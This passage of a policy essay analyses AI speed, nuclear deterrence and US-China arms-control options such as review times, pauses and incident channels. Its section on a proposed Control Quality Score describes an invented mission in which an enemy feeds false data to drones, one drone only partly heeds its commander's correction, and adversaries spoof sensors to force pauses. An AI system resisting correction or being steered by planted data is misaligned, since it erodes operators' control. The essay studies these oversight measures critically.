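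He also argues that speed can give the defender's leaders more time to think, because software can identify a launch sooner. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to confirm the launch. Cutting confirmation to two minutes leaves 13 minutes for the decision instead of seven. The usual worry is that speed leaves less time to decide. Whether it helps here depends on whether the government uses the extra time to deliberate or to launch earlier.

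The rest of the argument is about trust. The perceived effectiveness of a new technology can run above or below its real effectiveness, and Horowitz divides the process into three periods:

1. In the automation bias period, people trust the technology more than it deserves. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews put too much faith in a system for telling friend from foe and shot down friendly aircraft.
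2. In the trust gap period, the technology is better than people think. Union generals in the American Civil War stuck with familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations close to reality.

Overconfidence is the most dangerous error for stability. A government might believe its AI makes *F* equal to −2 when the true value is −8. If *S* is −10, this belief lowers its threshold from 80% to 20%, even though its weapons are no faster. Too little trust can also do harm, for example if officers ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust might be useful in missile warning, to guard against believing the machine too readily.

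This is a good answer to the claim that faster AI must destabilise every nuclear rivalry. It is less reassuring about the weaker side of an unequal rivalry, because the slower state may also doubt its ability to retaliate. Autocratic governments may have another reason to automate, since they often distrust their own soldiers. Horowitz acknowledges that militaries have only begun to put AI into nuclear systems, so there isn't yet enough evidence to settle the question.

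### Testing the fear in crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment on how people respond to a rival's AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The countries were fictional so that players would be less likely to act on their views of China or the United States.

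The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups, whose briefings differed only in their information about Purple's AI. One group had an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were roughly level with Green's. The other knew that Purple used AI but not how far it had built AI into its decisions. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script, which made the crisis worse in each of three rounds. The second round began with a limited missile strike that killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

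In the first round, players chose from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The groups didn't differ significantly in how forceful their choices were overall, but mid-level measures to test the rival made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the other group's. In the next two rounds, players rated how far their response might escalate the conflict, from 1 for no risk to 6 for a large nuclear attack on civilians. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

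The two groups chose differently in the third round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. Those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. The uninformed group acted more forcefully without seeing a significantly higher risk of nuclear war. In a real crisis, leaders might likewise make escalation more likely without realizing it.

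CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect the perceived risk of escalation. But the games varied what players knew about the balance rather than the balance itself, so the results are more informative about secrecy than about a speed gap. Neither group faced a rival it knew to be faster, and the experiment didn't compare players with plenty of time to players with little.

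The sample was also small. With 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a very large difference, about one standard deviation, but could easily miss a smaller one. If players' ratings typically varied by one point, a difference that large would be the gap between expecting conventional strikes on nuclear forces and expecting a limited nuclear attack. CSIS calls for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and further versions of the game in which the rival has more AI or none.

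### Does speed win?

Whatever the evidence, officials in Washington and Beijing have said they strongly believe in moving quickly. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". His strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) requires monthly reports on how fast the main AI projects are progressing and sets a goal of putting new commercial models into service within 30 days of public release.

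Most of this concerns the speed of development and adoption, rather than how fast a force reacts in combat. The same is true of Hegseth's speech that month. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said "speed wins; speed dominates" and then discussed how quickly the department deploys AI. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, says that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and promises to keep up with American AI companies.

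A rival could still read these slogans as a plan to fight faster than people can think. The memo gives some grounds for that reading, because one project would use AI agents from campaign planning to kill chain execution. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. The office that oversees responsible AI is understaffed, which does not suggest that caution comes first. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

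Chinese military writers draw similar conclusions from American operations. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that in April 2026 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, urged them to adopt AI faster, citing the Iran campaign. The high strike rate in that campaign, however, owed a lot to aircraft, weapons and years of planning. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes a gap between what the Chinese military has shown it can do with AI and what it expects. Chinese military writings often treat AI as a shortcut that could offset a lack of combat experience. If so, each side may be overestimating the other's AI as well as its own.

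Chinese writers also see an advantage in numbers. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises another *PLA Daily* article, which argues for winning with very large drone swarms. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, an old model of combat in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. In the usual form of the law, strength grows only in direct proportion to the rate at which each unit destroys opponents. A force whose drones shoot twice as fast is therefore twice as strong, but a rival can match it with 41% more drones. Real battles are more complicated, but the model gives little support to the idea that speed outweighs every other advantage.

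Preventing a battle is also different from winning one, because a state has to persuade its rival that its losses from attacking would be too great and that holding back would be safer. Schelling illustrates the second part with a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver accelerates and won't slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. This can work because the danger grows gradually, which gives the hitchhiker time to obey. If the car reached a fatal speed in a tenth of a second, both would die before the hitchhiker could respond.

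An automated force could have the same fault. Suppose software answers a rival's move within one second, but the rival's leaders need an hour to understand the response and withdraw. By then the software could have answered a series of further moves, and the leaders may no longer believe that withdrawing will stop it. Someone has to judge whether the rival is backing down and, if so, hold fire. The players in the CSIS games seem to have understood this, since they paid more attention to the intentions of Purple's leaders than to its algorithms, and some wanted to slow events to allow time for diplomacy.

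Supporters of speed can reasonably reply that judgement is of little use to a government whose headquarters has already been destroyed, and that an automatic response may deter because nobody can call it off. Schelling recognised that the risk of losing control can deter. But this works only if the rival can avoid setting off the response, and a false alarm could set it off when the rival has done nothing. Speed is most useful for deterrence when it protects the ability to retaliate. If a state is threatening to respond to an invasion that would take weeks, making the first decision in ten seconds rather than ten minutes adds very little to deterrence.

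### Would publishing the gap help?

If beliefs matter more than measured speeds, two rivals might become safer by measuring and publishing the gap. The best evidence comes from the CSIS players who didn't know Purple's capabilities. They chose stronger strikes, and they said that a shared understanding of both sides' AI would make the situation more stable. Scharre argues more generally, in the interview with Rodriguez, that countries may go to war because they disagree about who is stronger, and that algorithms are much harder to compare than tanks or aircraft. An agreed measurement could remove some of that disagreement.

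A test could also reassure a government that had overestimated the gap. Suppose the slower side thinks its rival's software would save the rival an hour, and so puts the loss from being struck at 10. A test shows that the end-to-end gap is only 54 seconds, and the government lowers its estimate of the loss to 5. Its threshold rises from 20% to 40%.

But the figure could be bad news. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that being struck would cost 4 or 10, which averages 7, and that publication would reveal which is right. Peace is still worth 0 and striking first −2. What the government does depends on how likely it already thinks an attack is:

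| Estimated chance of attack | Before publication | If the cost is 4 | If the cost is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | waits | waits | waits |
| 25% | waits | waits | strikes |
| 35% | strikes | waits | strikes |
| 60% | strikes | strikes | strikes |

At 25%, publishing the gap can start a war that wouldn't otherwise have happened, while at 35% it can prevent one. At 10%, neither result leads to a strike, so the safest time to publish is well before a crisis. The slower side could then use the time to hide its missiles better or spread them out, but it might equally use it to remove human approval from its own systems. Altmann and Sauer warn that rivals have more reason to speed up when they watch each other's advances and guess at what they can't see.

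A timed test shows only the least a state can do, so a rival would probably believe an alarming result and doubt a reassuring one. This weakens the case for publication. If the government in the table ignored any report that the cost was only 4, publication could still start a war at 25% but could no longer prevent one at 35%.

The faster side might also learn from the published figures that its rival needs five minutes to respond, and so expect a first strike to go better. If it values being struck at −4, raising the value of striking first from −2 to −1 lowers the perceived chance of being attacked at which it would strike first from 50% to 25%. Publishing a single figure could therefore make both governments more willing to attack.

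The United States and China may both prefer not to publish information about their AI. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious about sharing information that could reveal what its AI can do or help China improve its own. UTS (2025) describes a Chinese arms control tradition that puts military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassurance, and says the government's November 2025 white paper reflects it. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) says China embraces transparency only selectively.

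Publishing a single figure for the speed gap looks riskier than keeping it private, at least between rivals who already fear an attack. Exchanging general information about where each side uses AI seems safer, because it would reduce the kind of ignorance that CSIS tested without revealing how many seconds an attacker would have to act.

A faster state could also reassure its rival by visibly giving up some of its ability to surprise. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared safe. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business otherwise. Similarly, a rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system. Or it could move its missiles 1,000 km farther back, adding about ten minutes to the flight of a weapon travelling at five times the speed of sound. The rival could verify the move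 by satellite, and ten minutes is far more than most software improvements would save. But the move wouldn't protect the rival against a cyberattack, and the state could bring mobile missiles forward again in a crisis, though probably not without the rival noticing.

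## Rules on human decision time and warning between states

States can also agree on rules that manage speed without revealing which side is faster. A rule might require a person to take part in certain decisions, automatic systems to stop at certain points, or a government to warn its rival when something goes wrong. The United States and China have made several loose promises of this kind since 2024.

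### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House readout, the US government's published summary of the meeting.

The promise doesn't set a minimum time for the decision, so a president who followed a computer's advice after ten seconds would still be keeping it. The promise also doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or lists the options. Lonergan sees risks in bringing AI into military decisions even if neither country fully hands over control of its nuclear weapons.

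The promise contains nothing a rival can measure, but it is easy to make because, as Horowitz argues, leaders want to keep this decision for themselves. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike probably gives up the most, since automatic retaliation is one way to deter such an attack. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it may be giving up slightly more.

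Russia wasn't part of the 2024 agreement. In November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and US presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks either, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. Human control would be a fairly easy subject for that dialogue, because no state would have to give up a weapon.

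### The US-China understandings of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

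More than two years passed without another official round of talks, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and each government gave its own account of the results.

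| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | The two countries will set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents | They "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and AI must stay under human control |
| November 2026 | They agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved | Xi said they should communicate more about AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control |

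The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese texts still call it AI. In the September passages that Lonergan quotes, only the American text mentions the incident channel.

Before Xi's visit, US officials proposed a channel for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. If either government learned of an incident from another source, it could measure how long its rival took to report it. If two swarms of drones fought for five seconds, a message sent 20 minutes later would be far too late to stop the fight, but it might arrive before either country moved its ships. Sending a message would take both sides about the same effort. Deciding which incidents to report could be harder, because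 the government that uses more AI would have more incidents and would reveal more about its systems.

The evidence for the November understanding is an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC the day after the meeting. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he mentioned only the launch of a major operation. The first version could require a person to look at every target Maven suggests, while the last would allow a president to order a war and let software choose all the targets.

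Xinhua reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, that Xi called for human control of AI. It doesn't say that Trump and Xi agreed on this, though it does say they agreed on a plan for building a stable relationship, and it doesn't mention military AI. Bessent may still be right, since readouts leave things out, but China could easily deny having made the promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work.

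### A minimum time for human review

Setting a minimum time could make "a human being involved" more precise. The parties would list certain actions, such as bombing a target on land, and promise not to release a weapon until the full file had been on an officer's screen for, say, 60 seconds. Inspectors could check this afterwards from time-stamped approval records like those Gubrud and Altmann proposed.

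Whether 60 seconds is reasonable depends on how much time the situation allows. A radar 20 metres above the sea can't see a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The time available then depends on the missile's speed:

| Situation | Time available | Time left after a 60-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike planned three days ahead | 72 hours | 71 hours 59 minutes |
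| Missile launcher likely to drive away in ten minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Missile at 250 m/s, first seen at 28 km | 112 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Missile at 850 m/s, first seen at 28 km | 33 seconds | none (27 seconds too late) |
| Missile already 20 seconds away | 20 seconds | none (40 seconds too late) |

The rule has almost no drawback for the planned strike. But it would forbid the crew to defend itself against the last two missiles, and no government would agree to that. Instead, an officer could take 60 seconds in advance to decide whether to switch on automatic defence for a limited area and number of hours. The software could then fire at incoming missiles without further approval. A treaty would need a narrow definition of defence, perhaps covering only objects already in flight. Otherwise a state could bomb a launcher and call it defence because the launcher might fire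 one day.

A 60-second rule also slows a campaign less than it might appear to. One desk, staffed around the clock, could approve 1,440 targets a day, more than the roughly 1,000 that US forces struck on the first day in Iran. Even at ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large military could easily provide.

The faster side would still lose part of its advantage. In the earlier example, one state's software needs 10 seconds for a decision and the other's needs 60. Without review, the first state can make 60 consecutive decisions in ten minutes and the second can make 10. If both add a 60-second review, the first can make 8 and the second can make 5. The first state still finishes any single decision 50 seconds earlier, so it keeps its lead in a contest that one decision settles. But it loses most of its lead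 in a long exchange, where each side keeps reacting to the other.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of judgement. An officer could open 20 files together, wait a minute and approve them all. Each record would show 60 seconds, although the officer had spent an average of three seconds on each target. The parties could ban overlapping reviews, but an officer could still let the minute pass without studying the file. Even a careful officer can only judge what is in the file. Before the strike on the school in Minab, a minute of review would probably have helped only if the file had shown that the data was about nine years old.

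A military could test judgement better by planting 20 bad recommendations, such as a target that is really a clinic, in an officer's normal work during exercises and counting how many the officer rejects. If officers with a minute reject 15 of the 20 and officers with five seconds reject 4, the extra time helps, but if both groups reject 4, it only adds delay. Rivals probably wouldn't show each other these results, for the same reasons they hide their response times, but each could use the test to decide what minimum decision time was worth proposing.

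### Pauses that start automatically

A review rule depends on a person seeing each decision coming. When two states' autonomous systems meet unexpectedly, people may not notice anything until the shooting has started. Suppose one drone fires a single shot, and each shot from either side draws an average of 1.5 shots from the other half a second later. After ten rounds, or about five seconds, the two sides will have fired roughly 113 shots. If both sides' software had stopped after three rounds, the total would have been about five.

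The parties could therefore promise that their drones will stop attacking after a fixed number of shots, or when an encounter goes outside the limits the designers expected, and wait for a person to restart them. Stock exchanges use similar circuit breakers, but here each state would have to halt its own side. Each military could see on its own sensors whether the other's drones had stopped, so a breach would be easier to notice than a secret change to a targeting program. It might still notice too late, because a swarm that has stopped is an easy target for one that hasn't. A state could protect itself by letting paused drones shoot only at incoming weapons.

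*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests a broader trigger called an irreversibility budget. Every action an AI system takes gets a score from 0 to 1 according to how hard it is to undo. Searching a database scores 0 and authorising a weapon's release scores 1. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the system has to stop until a person authorises it to continue.

Under such a budget, a faster drone needs a person sooner, and nobody has to measure its speed. If the budget is 5, a drone that releases a weapon every two seconds has to stop after about ten seconds, while one that releases a weapon every two minutes can continue for about ten minutes. Sahoo also sets a limit for the whole group. In an example with eight drones, each may use up to 5, for a possible total of 40, but the group has to stop at 25.

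Pauses do more harm to the side that relies more on autonomous weapons and has fewer people to restart them. An enemy could also exploit the pauses by firing a few shots to make a swarm stop, then attacking with crewed aircraft, which the agreement doesn't cover.

### Scores for human control

The budget is one part of a larger proposal. Sahoo thinks that militaries should stop asking whether a person controls an AI system, yes or no, and measure how good the control is from minute to minute. The measure is the Control Quality Score, which runs from 0 to 1 and has six components:

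| Component | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretation | How closely the system's understanding of orders matches what the operator meant |
| Correction | How far the system changes its behaviour when corrected, compared with the change the operator wanted |
| Beliefs | The largest gap between the system's confidence in an assessment and the operator's |
| Irreversibility | How much of the budget is left |
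| Freshness | How recently the operator and the system last synchronised |
| Coherence | The share of a group's members that respond and behave consistently |

The score is the lowest of the six, so good results on the other five can't make up for a bad one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally, and from 0.6 to 0.8, the operators check more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the system may take only actions it can undo. From 0.2 to 0.4, a person must authorise each action, and below 0.2, the system takes no autonomous actions.

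Sahoo works through an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. Three drones treat the data as real, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to ignore the target, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, and the score falls to 0.58. After the commander resets that drone's beliefs, the score recovers to 0.71, and then to 0.86 at the next scheduled check.

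States could promise to keep this score above an agreed minimum. Sahoo wants an international standard that governments can use to assess each other's systems and verify treaties, but acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the components against real missions. The correction component, for instance, is the drone's measured response divided by a target, and the target appears to change during the example. At the start, a response of 0.92 gives a component of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. When the drone resists, a response of 0.4 gives 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the lowest score would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, on the edge of the level where each action needs permission. Two governments using different targets could therefore report quite different scores for the same event.

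Another problem with the irreversibility component is that it falls as the drone uses its budget, even if the operator approves of everything the drone does. Once a drone has used more than 2 of its 5 units, the component drops below 0.6 and the rules freeze the budget, so a commander who sets a budget of 5 can use only about 2.

None of the six components measures how long a person has to decide. Freshness comes closest, but a system could make hundreds of decisions between two updates and still score well. The scores would most disadvantage states that give AI systems complicated missions, since a simple drone that flies a fixed route is very unlikely to misread an order.

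Sahoo also warns that an enemy could lower the score, for example with false sensor data, to force a rival's systems to stop. As a defence, Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them at random. That would help in a battle, but it makes the score hard to use in a treaty, because a state can't show that it has kept to a threshold it won't disclose.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

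Older rules for ships avoid most of these measurement problems. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two governments promised that their ships would stay "well clear" of each other, would not practise attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and would signal their intentions. The agreement didn't limit the size or quality of either navy.

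CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. Drones have already been involved in escalating incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. CNAS mainly worries that software follows its programming even when the situation has changed. A human captain understands an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and in 2021 CNAS thought no AI system could. Today's language models can make sense of such an order, but many drones run much simpler software. Two countries' models might also interpret "well clear" differently, so an agreement for machines would need to give the distance in kilometres.

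A minimum distance between unmanned craft gives their operators a minimum time to react. Both sides can check the distance on their own radar, without having to find out how fast the other's software reacts. Two unmanned boats heading straight at each other at 20 metres per second close the gap at 40, so if they start 2 km apart, the operators have 50 seconds to react. For two drone aircraft flying at 100 metres per second each, 2 km gives only ten seconds, and they would need to stay 12 km apart to give operators a minute.

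Distance rules are more restrictive for the side that uses close approaches to gather intelligence or assert a claim. The United States and China both do this in the South China Sea, so each might give something up. The rules would do nothing about cyberattacks, where distance doesn't matter.

An agreement would also have to deal with false claims of malfunction. If a state's drone fires on a rival's ship and the state reports a malfunction through the incident channel, the rival can't tell whether the report is true. If the rival believed every such report, the state could attack without consequences. The parties could discourage false reports by requiring any state that reports a malfunction to ground all drones of that type for a week, which a state with a real malfunction would probably want to do anyway.

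### The United Nations talks

In November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to develop international rules for autonomous weapons. They had been discussing these weapons there since 2014. The United States and Russia have long resisted binding rules.

A 2023 report from the talks' group of government experts gives some idea of what the rules might limit. It called on states to restrict, where necessary, an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, but it did not list speed.

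Limits on duration and scale would affect fast weapons differently. A weapon that attacks every ten seconds can carry out 360 attacks in an authorised hour, and one twice as fast can carry out 720, so a limit on duration alone favours the faster weapon. If each may carry out only 20 attacks per authorisation, the slower weapon has to stop after 200 seconds and the faster one after 100. Inspectors could also count attacks more easily than they could time software. But an officer could renew the authorisation every 100 seconds, so a limit on scale works best together with a minimum review time. The limit on scale would most constrain states that plan to use very large numbers of cheap drones with few operators.

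Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said on 30 June 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. According to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, he saw broad agreement that humans must control the use of force and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. He also suggested that states could promise not to cross technical thresholds defined by scientists, and hoped that the United States and China would take this up. Agreeing on thresholds may be difficult, since in the missile defence talks of the 1990s each government preferred ones that its own programmes could meet. Scientists might choose more neutral thresholds, but governments would still have to accept them.

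### The objections to a bargain

The main American objection is that any real limit would help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone slows down, and gains more if it then speeds up in secret. The leader would give up something valuable for very little in return.

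Dodge and Hochberg also argue that laws and courts would make American officials and companies keep to a treaty more or less faithfully, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. Better inspections wouldn't necessarily help. In the 1930s, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny China advanced chips and move as fast as it can.

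This argument is a strong objection to a minimum review time. If the United States kept to the minimum in a war and China didn't, American officers would lose a minute on every decision. Even if both kept to it, the faster state would lose most of its advantage in a long exchange. A government that doubts its rival's promise might drop its own review first. CNAS quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could "make decisions faster, even if they’re bad".

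The claim that China intends to cheat is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg infer it mostly from China's record on trade agreements and from German and Soviet behaviour, but a country that cheats on trade may still want to avoid an accidental war. China also has reasons to keep people in charge. It warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a danger to the Party's security. These reasons might well lead China to follow a rule meant to prevent accidents, but they would matter much less if its leaders had already decided to attack.

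The United States also might not lose much by promising what it already does. American commanders insist that people make the final decision on every target. If this is true and will stay true, a written promise would mainly limit future governments. The United States would lose more if officials want to keep the option of removing people from these decisions later.

Chinese officials and scholars have mostly argued for more cooperation, though not always for limits on China itself. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules in China's favor. Xiao argues for practical cooperation on safety alongside competition. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel who spoke at the same event as Geiss, wants the United States and China to lead the rule-making because they are the dominant AI powers. Trump seems less willing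 to accept general rules. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported the two leaders' disagreement on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

With nuclear weapons, the two countries' positions are reversed. The United States has many more, and China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Trump says that when he asks Chinese officials to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement in Shenzhen did not repeat the demand for cuts first. But in both fields, the side with more to give up seems to see little reason to go first.

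Lonergan describes the September dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The leader's objection mostly doesn't apply to them, because they don't limit either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries. Bessent made a similar point about Shenzhen when he said that keeping a human involved had nothing to do with competition. But such measures don't slow any weapon down, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

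Communication channels between states are easy to abandon. China and the United States held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off nuclear talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI incident channel could close in the same way when the two militaries most needed it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted longer, perhaps because naval officers ran it and met every year to review recent incidents, even when their governments were in dispute. An AI channel run by the officers who operate the drones might therefore last longer than one run by a treasury secretary.
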